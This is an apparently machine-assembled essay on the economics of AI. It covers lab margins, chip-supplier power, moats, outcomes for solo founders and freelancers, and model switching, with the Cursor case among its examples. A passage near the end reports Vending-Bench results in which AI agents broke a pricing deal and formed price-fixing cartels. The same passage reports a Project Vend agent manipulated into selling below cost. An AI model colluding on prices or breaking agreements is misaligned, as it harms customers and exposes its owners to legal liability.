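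Long contracts make it hard for newcomers to enter the market. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Competition between labs doesn't protect their customers from price increases caused by scarce chips. If a shortage raises the cost of the writer's request from 10 cents to 15, it does so for every lab, so none can win customers by keeping the price at 10. The price rises to 15 cents, the labs still make no profit, and the computing suppliers get the extra five cents.

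Nvidia and TSMC have charged less than many buyers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies are holding prices down to make the market grow. This pricing weakens the claim that the suppliers are already taking the gain. If an hour of computing is worth $10 to a buyer whose contract price is $4, the buyer gets the other $6. In 2026, part of that difference went to cloud companies and labs that had secured capacity early.

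Nvidia also has powerful suppliers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the supply of memory, whose price rose sixfold in the year to May. Moriarty (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* that Huang, then the chief executive, had prepared investors in August for lower margins after the company absorbed higher costs. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of what it sold, but it expected to keep 71 or 72 cents in the next quarter.

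### Rebuilding the work around AI

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also doubt that most organisations need a more capable model. A tax authority can already use AI to compare returns and flag likely fraud. But it must justify every decision against a taxpayer and defend it on appeal, and a better model does little to speed that up. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on moving hospital records onto computers. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients.

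An organisation that reorganises successfully can therefore gain a lot from a very cheap model, but it keeps the gain only while its competitors find it difficult to do the same. Once every writer has learned to make a page in 12 minutes, the price of a page falls and the shops get the saving, as they did before. The argument is stronger for a tax authority or a hospital, which has no rivals ready to copy it quickly, than for a freelancer.

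### Six earlier industries

Narayanan and Kapur looked for precedents in railways, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation. All needed huge investments before they could earn much. In most, the builders ended up with thin margins, and other businesses got most of the benefit. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2 to 4 per cent. In the late 1990s, fibre-optic capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, telecommunications companies lost about $2 trillion in market value, and internet companies later built their businesses on the cheap capacity.

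Until 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, American railways returned about 15 per cent a year on capital, but many went bankrupt after more lines opened. Narayanan and Kapur therefore give little weight to one good quarter at an AI company.

Cloud computing and TSMC are partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive to leave, with special services, charges for moving data out and discounts for committed spending. TSMC has few rivals that can make the most advanced chips. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's, suggests that the low profits in railways, electricity and telecommunications may have come from government regulation rather than the economics of infrastructure. If he is right, the precedents are a weaker guide to AI companies, which face no price regulation.

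Selling more wouldn't easily make up for thin margins. Investors may put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion in five years, the industry would need $800 billion a year in profit, which at a 5 per cent margin takes $16 trillion of annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion would take $32 trillion of annual revenue, about a quarter of the world's current annual output.

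These figures are probably too high because they count the cost of the data centres twice. An ordinary net margin, like the airlines' 2 to 4 per cent, is what remains after a company has deducted the wear on its equipment, so the investment does not have to be recovered from that margin. If data centres and chips made up half of the industry's costs, it would need revenue of $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year to break even, which is still a lot to earn from a product whose price keeps falling.

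### How the labs could escape

Narayanan and Kapur nevertheless think the labs will probably make lasting profits by selling products and services that are harder to replace than a model. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an early attempt at an AI that works like a member of staff. If an assistant like that learned how every team in a company operates, the company might find it almost impossible to get rid of.

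They describe five kinds of moat, meaning a defence that keeps customers from leaving or prices from falling:

- **Stored work and knowledge.** A product accumulates a customer's documents, history and working methods, so leaving means rebuilding them. Narayanan and Kapur see this as promising but aren't sure it will last. Much of a company's data sits in other firms' software, such as Salesforce, and open standards could make it easy to move.
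- **Other users and developers.** Windows became more useful as people wrote programs for it. They think AI companies have little of this so far. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed, and add-ons for Claude are too few to hold anyone. Training on customers' private data could change that, but most businesses won't allow it yet.
- **Contracts and bundles.** Long agreements and prepaid credits tie customers in, but large buyers can negotiate their way out and competition regulators can easily spot the terms. Adding AI to software that a company already pays for is more powerful, though it mainly helps Microsoft and Google.
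- **Habits and trust.** Workers may lose the skill to do a job unaided, or learn to use only one company's tools. Users can grow attached to a model's manner, and in 2025 their protests made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o. Narayanan and Kapur say these effects are poorly understood but could slow switching even when it costs almost nothing.
- **Charging for results.** A provider could take a fee for each customer complaint it resolves. They consider this unlikely soon, because results are hard to measure and both sides can cheat. A customer could put three complaints into one request, and the provider could close a complaint without solving it. It also depends on having some other hold over the customer.

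A small amount of lock-in can be worth a lot to the seller. Suppose a bookkeeper working alone pays $20 a month for an AI product that has learned her clients' habits, and a rival charges the same for one just as good. Switching would take her 20 hours, worth $50 each, or $1,000 in total. Spread over the two more years she expects to stay in business, that is about $42 a month, so the provider could raise her price to almost $62 before she left. Her price would probably stay at $20 if she kept her notes and instructions in ordinary files.

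### Where the two essays part

Both essays expect little lasting profit from selling access to models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that the labs will miss out on most of the gain, while Narayanan and Kapur say this assumes the labs could never sell anything else.

If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, a small firm can rely on cheap models and should put its effort into reorganising its work. They still worry that competition between labs might fail. They want Europe and other middle powers to pay for a shared open-weight model, one or two steps behind the best, so that there is always an alternative.

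If Narayanan and Kapur are right, the model can stay cheap while the product around it gets expensive. Small application companies would also have to compete with the labs moving into their markets. But Narayanan and Kapur write mainly about large business customers. A freelancer stores less in any one product and can leave more quickly, though she has no procurement department to negotiate for her.

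### Why one company may not take the whole market

If competition pushed prices all the way down to marginal cost, as in Bertrand's argument, companies that couldn't recover their training costs would eventually drop out, and the survivors could then raise prices. Some legal scholars and economists fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that it isn't.

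High training costs matter less if the market is very large. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and outside guesses for GPT-5 are closer to $1 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a market of that size can support several companies that each pay for their own training.

Followers can also train a nearly equal model for far less. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $500 million in eight months and $125 million in two years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for a little over $5 million, although that excludes the research behind it. With costs falling this fast, a new company can replace one that drops out.

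People who expect low margins argue that network effects are weaker in AI than they were in social media. They say the most important training now has models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and engineers can build these exercises without having the most users.

Goldstein and Salib point out that differences between models work against very low margins. Some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing software. These differences make it harder for one company to win every customer, but they also let several companies charge more than their costs. Goldstein and Salib welcome some temporary profit because it rewards companies for making better models.

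In one scenario, AI companies' margins almost disappear. By 2045, four companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep 1 per cent, or $100 billion, as profit. Their combined profits equal about 0.06 per cent of the world economy's annual output of $672 trillion. Most of the gain goes to the rest of society, unless a supplier such as a chip maker has enough market power to capture it.

### When nobody can serve every customer

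In Bertrand's model of price competition, sellers can serve every customer they win. AI companies often can't, because they don't have enough computing capacity. Suppose customers want 100 million pages a month and will pay up to $2.52 for each. Two providers can each serve 60 million, at a cost of ten cents a page. If one charges ten cents, it sells 60 million pages, and the other can sell the remaining 40 million at $2.52 each, for a profit of $96.8 million. Neither would charge less than about $1.71, the price at which selling 60 million pages earns the same profit. If each could serve all 100 million pages, the price would fall to ten cents.

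In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argued in May that the shortage would let the labs keep their profits. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent during the year. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, was spending on Claude at a rate of $10.95 million a year and would have paid far more for a faster version of Anthropic's best model. They expected competition to have little effect on the prices of the best models, and said there was "no going back" to low margins.

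Price cuts followed in the summer. Woolf reports that by October the average cost per token on one service that gives developers access to many models had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level, although total spending had gone up. The shortage didn't prevent a price war, but the labs' margins may have held up if their costs fell as fast. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as companies build more data centres and get more out of each chip.

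### A lead that grows by itself

A lab could avoid competing on price if its models helped it extend its lead. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software used to run it, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent. It says the model's experiments also raised the efficiency of token production by more than 15 per cent. People directed the work, but OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which better models find the next savings sooner.

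In Bertrand's model, savings like these raise a lab's profit only if its rivals don't make them too. Suppose two labs each start with a cost of ten cents a request, and one cuts its cost by 20 per cent with each of five new models while the other's cost stays the same. The first lab's cost falls to about 3.3 cents, so it can charge just under ten cents and keep nearly 6.7 cents a request. If both labs make the same savings, the price falls to 3.3 cents and customers get the whole benefit.

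The lead could be in quality as well as cost. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call a model that improves itself the extreme case of the learning effect that helped Google. Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that one lab will suddenly leap ahead and leave the others behind. OpenAI's results show that AI is already speeding up part of the work of improving models, but they don't show whether one lab can keep the gains to itself.

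Some buyers, such as programmers with a difficult job, will pay for a model that is only slightly better. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Narayanan and Kapur, expects the market to split, with people at the forefront of their fields paying high prices for the labs' own products and everyone else using open models. He also expects the labs to let the business of renting out their models decline, to protect the products that earn them more. A small software company might then have to build on open models while competing with products that run on better ones.

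## What individuals and small firms using AI have earned

If individuals keep the gain from cheap AI, the typical solo founder should be earning more than a few years ago. If competition passes the gain to customers, or sellers spend it on reaching them, the typical founder should be no better off, though a few may be doing very well. Stripe's published figures on its own customers fit the second case better.

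### Stripe's solo founders

Stripe Atlas is a service that sets up companies for founders. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that people with no co-founder accounted for 63 per cent of the C corporations formed through Atlas in early figures for the second quarter of 2026, a record. (A C corporation is the type of American company that outside investors usually want.)

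The median solo company from 2025 took in 23 per cent less in its first six months than the median one from 2024, while revenue in the top tenth rose by 19 per cent. Four years ago, founders in the top tenth made about 34 times as much as the median founder in their first six months, compared with 61 times as much in 2025. The ratio for 2024, calculated from the two percentage changes, was about 39, so most of the increase came between 2024 and 2025.

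The median can fall even if nobody does worse. If five founders earn $200, $600, $1,000, $3,000 and $40,000, the median is $1,000. If the next year's group has five founders with the same results and two more who earn $100 and $300, the median drops to $600. Cheap AI could have this effect by drawing in people who otherwise wouldn't have started a company. But weak newcomers also lower the cut-off for the top tenth, so they can't explain the 19 per cent rise. Strong founders may be getting more out of AI, or winning a larger share of customers.

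Carey also compared the middle and top tenths among thousands of solo companies formed in 2022 and 2023.

| Solo companies on Stripe Atlas | Middle tenth | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Countries sold to in the first month | 3 | 10 |
| Countries outside the US sold to by month 24 | 6 | 40 |
| Share of revenue from abroad | 2% | 51% |
| First-month customers who came back the next month | 8% | nearly 30% |

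Most of these differences concern finding and keeping customers. The top founders were also about twice as likely to sell a product that depends on AI. After two years, companies with such products had almost twice the revenue of the others, and the advantage held from roughly the median company up to the 95th percentile. This is the best sign in Stripe's data that AI has helped more than a small elite, but it covers people who sell AI products, not those who use AI in other work, such as a bookkeeper who does the same books faster. Carey also counted only companies with at least two years of revenue, which excludes those that closed early.

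Solo companies earned more at first than companies with several founders, but by month 24 the top tenth of companies with several founders had 53 per cent more revenue than the top tenth of solo ones. Among companies without outside investment, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5 per cent.

Stripe has a reason to make solo founding look attractive, and Carey's article ends with an advertisement for Atlas. The falling median is more believable because it doesn't help sell the service.

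### More million-dollar businesses

The number of solo businesses earning over $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stripe data in The Peak's *Solopreneur businesses are on the rise*. Comparing US Census Bureau figures from before and after 2022 would be misleading, because the bureau changed its method that year. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) explains that the bureau used to assume any business above certain income limits had employees, even if the owner reported none. When it raised those limits, the number of high-earning solo businesses in its statistics jumped.

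Stripe can't tell whether a business has employees when it signs up, so some of its evidence covers firms of all sizes. New businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were roughly 30 per cent more likely to reach $1 million in total revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. Tedeschi and colleagues cite this against the suspicion that many new businesses are fakes or empty shells, since a wave of inactive companies would have lowered the proportion reaching $1 million.

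They credit AI with filling gaps that founders once had to fill by hiring. AI can't be the whole explanation, because registrations of new businesses in Australia, Finland and France have risen by 40 to 80 per cent since 2017, and part of that rise came before ChatGPT. Even if the share of solo businesses passing $1 million doubled from one in 5,000 to two in 5,000, the odds for an ordinary founder wouldn't change much.

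### What is left after costs

Revenue can be much higher than income. Okane Land's *The economics of a one-person AI business* cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which companies expected an average gross margin of 52 per cent on AI products in 2026, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for established software companies. It also cites a median monthly customer loss of 6.1 per cent for products that cost less than $25 a month.

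A founder with 100 customers who each pay $20 a month takes in $24,000 a year. At a 52 per cent margin, she has $12,480 left after paying for AI and other direct costs. If she loses about six customers a month, she has to find 73 new ones a year to stay at 100. Finding them all through ChatGPT advertisements at $160 each, the lowest cost worked out earlier for software, would cost $11,680 and leave her with $800. If they came through recommendations instead, she would keep nearly all of the $12,480.

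The odds of earning much were poor before generative AI too. In 2022 the data company Scraping Fish looked at all 937 products on the website Indie Hackers whose revenue Stripe had verified. More than half were making nothing, and about 5 per cent made over $100,000 a year. At a 2025 conference for founders without outside investors, 28 per cent of attendees reported more than $100,000 a month, but the attendees were people who had already succeeded and paid to be there.

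### Ordinary solo businesses

Official statistics cover many more people, including hairdressers, drivers and those with a small sideline. In 2022 the United States had 29.8 million businesses without employees, with total receipts of $1.7 trillion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Statistics Shed Light on Self-Employment by Sector and State* (2025). That is an average of about $57,000 each, before expenses.

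The number of U.S. businesses without employees grew by an average of 2.7 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 1.1 per cent for businesses with employees. Growth was fastest in 2021 and 2022, at 4.9 and 4.7 per cent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployer Businesses Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). The move towards working alone was therefore under way before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the figures end too early to show whether AI has raised the typical owner's income.

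Surveys are more recent but depend on what owners believe. According to the Star-Telegram's *Small businesses using AI are 20 times more likely to report revenue gains*, a 2026 report by QuickBooks, which sells accounting software, found that 43 per cent of small and midsize American firms using AI said it had increased their revenue, 2 per cent said it had reduced it, and 55 per cent reported neither. *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*, by the payroll software company Gusto, used payroll records from more than 400,000 firms and found rising revenue and hiring at firms whose staff do the kinds of work AI can help with. It did not measure whether the staff used AI, so other differences between, say, a design studio and a café could also explain the growth.

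Huxiu's interviews with Chinese founders show how little a solo AI business can bring in. Chen Hao, a product manager in Hangzhou, earned 30,000 yuan a month before he was laid off. He then made four products in two months, using AI that cut the time to build a demonstration website from a month to two hours. He did no marketing, and nobody used any of the products. His total revenue was a little over 2,000 yuan, while AI tools cost him 400 to 500 yuan a month. At one point his company had 986 yuan in the bank. Another founder, a programmer in Shenzhen, had a client who agreed to pay 100,000 yuan for a project, put down 20,000, and then decided to buy a product elsewhere. The programmer has gone back to a salaried job.

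### Many launches, few updates

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software for users to vote on. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025 the number of solo launches had grown nearly 90 per cent more than the number of team launches. The solo share rose most in fields where teams used to dominate, such as financial software.

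Most of these products had no update on the site within a year. The share was 95.1 per cent for solo launches before ChatGPT and 97 per cent for those after it. Some makers probably improved their products without posting about it, so fewer were abandoned than these figures suggest. The share with an update fell from 4.9 to 3 per cent, but if the number of solo launches doubled, the number of updated products would still have risen by about 22 per cent. AI may have led to more serious solo products as well as many more abandoned ones.

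Teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked launches rose from 50 to 53 per cent, and teams of five or more gained most. Kim and colleagues argue that the best products still need several people's knowledge and judgement. Rankings measure how much attention a product gets on launch day, not what it earns, and larger teams may have more friends to vote for them. But Stripe's revenue figures show a similar advantage for teams after two years.

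### Randomised trials

People who use AI well might have succeeded without it. A randomised trial deals with this by randomly choosing who gets AI help, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to that help.

In an early trial in Kenya, from May to November 2023, researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food sellers and car washes, and gave half of them an adviser powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 through WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Otis and colleagues report in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* that they found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have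 gained over 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they chose to follow.

The trial's AI model is now very old, and a better one might give weak owners fewer bad suggestions to choose from. The trial is still better evidence about the average user than most other studies, because it measured profit and its participants were ordinary shopkeepers and traders.

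*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a newer trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups around the world. All of them received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. One group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the other attended workshops on general business skills. The trial therefore tested whether knowing where to use AI helps firms that already have access to it.

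The start-ups that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the comparison group. They wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment, and they didn't want to hire any more people than the others did. One company built a system that sorted bids, checked that they met the rules and set prices, without hiring technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

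The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the 1.9 figure doesn't describe a typical company. For example, if nine of ten start-ups without the case studies had revenue of $1,000 each and the tenth had $20,000, their total would be $29,000. If nine of ten start-ups with the case studies also made $1,000 each and the tenth made $46,100, their total would be $55,100, or 1.9 times as much, even though nine in ten had gained nothing. The real results were probably less extreme, but an average this high is compatible with small gains for most participants. The trial also compared companies that had the lessons with companies that didn't. If every competitor learned them, customers would start to get some of the benefit through lower prices.

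Online sellers have had smaller gains. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials at a large retail platform, where most sellers are small businesses. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3 per cent, but the comparison group had no live help. AI-written product descriptions and better handling of searches raised sales by 2 to 3 per cent, and using AI in advertising made no detectable difference.

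A 2 to 3 per cent rise would bring a seller with $10,000 of monthly sales an extra $200 to $300 a month, or $40 to $60 of profit if she keeps a fifth of each sale. Sales seemed to rise more for small and new sellers, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. In these trials the platform supplied the AI, so sellers got better descriptions without hiring anyone. The platform, which already had the customers, was doing the work of a freelancer who writes product pages.

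So far, few of these studies measure profit. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, a trial that offered an AI course to half its participants from October 2025, does. Aristidou et al. (2025), in *AI Adoption*, plan to check British small firms' survey answers against official company records in a trial that runs until 31 December 2026.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelancers sell single jobs to customers who can now try to do the work themselves. Early studies found modest losses in writing. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes one in which writers and others in exposed occupations had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less after ChatGPT's release. The review also reports that translators completed fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers completed more and earned more.

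A good record did little to protect freelancers. Xiang Hui, a co-author of the study of writers, said that top performers had suffered the largest setbacks, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025). But *AI and jobs* reports that the losses of high-quality workers were not always statistically significant.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 people on the freelance marketplace Upwork and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a program to use each person's profile, including education, experience, reviews and hourly rate, to predict how much work that person would get, then measured the weight of each item in the prediction. In the jobs most exposed to AI, the weight of skills and reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release, compared with jobs that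 AI barely affects. The weight of price rose by about 1.1 per cent, and work shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

These changes are small, but they were still growing at the end of the period. They also fit the competition argument. If AI makes everyone's pages decent, shops have less reason to pay extra for a writer with good reviews. Raj, a researcher quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, thinks AI lets less skilled freelancers compete with more skilled ones, and that the more skilled ones then apply for a wider range of jobs.

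Many people on Upwork earn nothing from it for months at a time. Siddiq and Zhang studied only people who had won a contract in 2022, yet these people had no contract in 52 per cent of the quarters covered. Some had probably found other work. The figures leave out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, so they may miss some of those who did worst.

Companies have moved money away from freelance marketplaces. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks payments made through Ramp by firms that were already hiring freelancers online in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85 per cent. For each dollar they cut from marketplace spending, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more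 on AI, and the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

At three cents of AI spending per dollar cut from freelancers, a company that stops paying a freelancer $1,000 spends $30 on AI and saves $970, minus the cost of its staff's time using the tool. That would be a large gain for the customer and a very small one for the model provider. However, some of the cut would have happened without AI. Stevens chose firms because they were hiring freelancers in 2022, and some of them must have stopped because they had a single project that ended. The heaviest AI users were also spending less on freelancers in early 2022 than in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

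Some freelancers are doing better. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compares job postings that involve AI with others in the same category and month. For AI work, fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, but hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. Both companies have an interest in AI being good for freelancers, and the small difference in hourly rates is the result that supports that view least.

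A freelancer who would otherwise have worked 40 hours at $50 an hour and earned $2,000 would work about 56 hours at $50.75 and earn about $2,860. The larger projects help her if she had no other work for the extra 16 hours, as is common on Upwork. If she could already fill her week at $50 an hour, she gains only 75 cents an hour.

Demand is also moving between trades. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, while video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Chin and colleagues found that categories where people use ChatGPT heavily lost share on Upwork and the others gained it in 43 of 63 types of work. The other 20 didn't follow this pattern, so heavy ChatGPT use is a poor predictor of what will happen to any single trade.

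More people are competing for freelance work. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled office workers in the United States and found that the share who freelanced had risen from 28 to 38 per cent in a year. Upwork itself isn't obviously profiting from AI, and it can't take a commission on jobs that customers do with ChatGPT. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026), the company cut its forecast of 2026 revenue from at least $760 million to at most $750 million and said it expected AI to automate more work.

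Freelancers in poorer countries face the same problem. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 21 of whom used generative AI. Sixteen of the 30 said it was replacing their kind of work, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could make one in at most 15 minutes. The interviews can't measure how common this is, but these freelancers, like the product-page writer, may need AI just to keep up.

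### Businesses that AI runs by itself

A user might earn more from an AI that could run a whole business on its own. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have tried this with small shops. In their first experiment, an agent called Claudius ran a kiosk in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for far less than they cost. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sells online for $15, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*.

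The second phase used stronger models and gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare, according to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shops still had trouble with the law and with customers who manipulated the agent. The customers were Anthropic's own staff, who enjoyed trying to trick the agent, and the shops didn't have to advertise to attract them. At Andon Labs' own office machines, the agents made the business decisions, but people could help with jobs such as restocking for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

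Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year and must deal with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. In a competitive version reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

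That is about $930 a month, which would be useful extra income from a real machine but would not replace a salary. Rival machines run by the same agent would probably lower the profit, although the agents sometimes avoided that by agreeing on prices. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to Distill Intelligence, and a human owner who profited from such an agreement could be in legal trouble.

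## Whether buyers can switch models, and what happens when providers enter their markets

The most a provider can charge depends on what its customer would use instead. Someone who uses AI to write product pages could switch to a slightly worse open-weight model. A company that has built its software around one model might need months to rebuild it for another, and the provider may also be planning to sell a competing product.

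### How many suppliers there are

In April 2026, the OECD counted 47 developers and 453 active language models, up from 22 models in January 2024. Over three years, the number of companies with a model that no rival beats at its price has risen from two to eight. A model usually keeps that position for only a few months. Citing *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) by Demirer and colleagues, the OECD notes that both the technology giants and the specialist labs keep losing their positions.

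Businesses' spending is much less spread out. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40 per cent of the business market for models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking of the three is less reliable than its finding that together they had nearly nine-tenths of the market.

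The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to four months, but a buyer who accepts the delay doesn't always save money. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much cheaper than Anthropic's best models, but since OpenAI's price cuts it costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. Meta added another free alternative in October when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*.

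### Why many buyers pay for the more expensive model

In 2025 open-weight models were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones, yet their share of use on OpenRouter stayed at around 22 to 25 per cent, apart from a brief rise to 35 per cent in the middle of the year. These figures are from *The Bifurcation in the AI Market* (Tunguz, 2025), which draws on the same OpenRouter report that found almost no relation between price and use.

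Open-weight models' share of spending would have been far smaller than their share of tokens. If they handle 25 of every 100 tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they receive about 3 per cent of the spending.

Most models on OpenRouter lost 60 to 70 per cent of their users within a month, and even Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better, kept only 40 to 50 per cent. People who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other customers probably switch less. Price was probably not the main reason users switched, since the open-weight models' share did not keep growing.

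Spellbook, the contract-review company, shows why a buyer might pay more for a better model. Its customers had complained that they had to run a review three or four times to find everything, so it moved its review tool from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*. A partner at a top law firm may bill $1,000 an hour, so a model that adds $5 to the cost of a review pays for itself if it saves that partner 18 seconds.

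Demand has been more sensitive to price in 2026. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model, which could include Anthropic's own smaller models. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was strict about discounts for business customers who had used up their prepaid tokens, and that OpenAI saw an opportunity and was more flexible.

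Then both companies cut their prices roughly in half. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that spending on AI grew only 1.5 per cent across August and September, after 42 per cent in July, while token use kept rising. If the average price halved, customers were using about twice as many tokens for the same money. The provider then supplies twice as much computing for no more revenue, which is a bad deal for it unless its cost per token falls just as fast or it would otherwise have lost the customer.

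According to the same summary, Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that price cuts had an effect of about $600 million on its revenue growth. That is less than 2 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but its biggest cuts came in September, the last month of that period.

Providers therefore seem to have pricing power over particular kinds of work, such as the lawyer's, until a rival's model becomes good enough for that work.

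### Cursor: a large customer and a competitor

The programming tool Cursor bought models from several companies and let programmers choose between them. In January 2025 its co-founder Aman Sanger said of Anthropic, "We are without a doubt their largest customer" (Schmalbach 2026, *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?*). The next month Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. By early 2026 Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, according to CB Insights figures cited by Brookings.

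A company like Cursor pays the provider's price for tokens, while the provider bears only the cost of producing them for its own product. Suppose a programmer uses $100 of Claude tokens a month at list prices. If Anthropic's margin on running its models is 70 per cent, as SemiAnalysis estimated in May, those tokens cost it $30. Anthropic could charge the programmer $60 for Claude Code and make $30, but Cursor would lose $40 at that price.

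Cursor can match the $60 price without losing money by running its own model. If that model did the same work for $25 of computing, Cursor would have to move at least 53 per cent of the programmer's work to it. A large discount from Anthropic would also help, if Cursor could get one.

Anthropic doesn't necessarily gain by undercutting Cursor, either. It makes $70 a month when the programmer uses Claude through Cursor and $30 when she uses Claude Code, so it makes $40 a month less from each programmer it wins over. Winning her over pays off only if there is more than a 57 per cent chance that Cursor would otherwise move her work to another company's model. Anthropic therefore has more reason to compete with Cursor when Cursor can switch models easily.

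Cursor built its own model, Composer, on top of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. At an event in 2026 it announced a successor, Composer 3. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*, one observer said Cursor had trained the new model from scratch, without Kimi. This is an expensive way to avoid relying on other companies' models. Cursor had raised $3.38 billion since its founding in 2022, some of it from OpenAI's own start-up fund.

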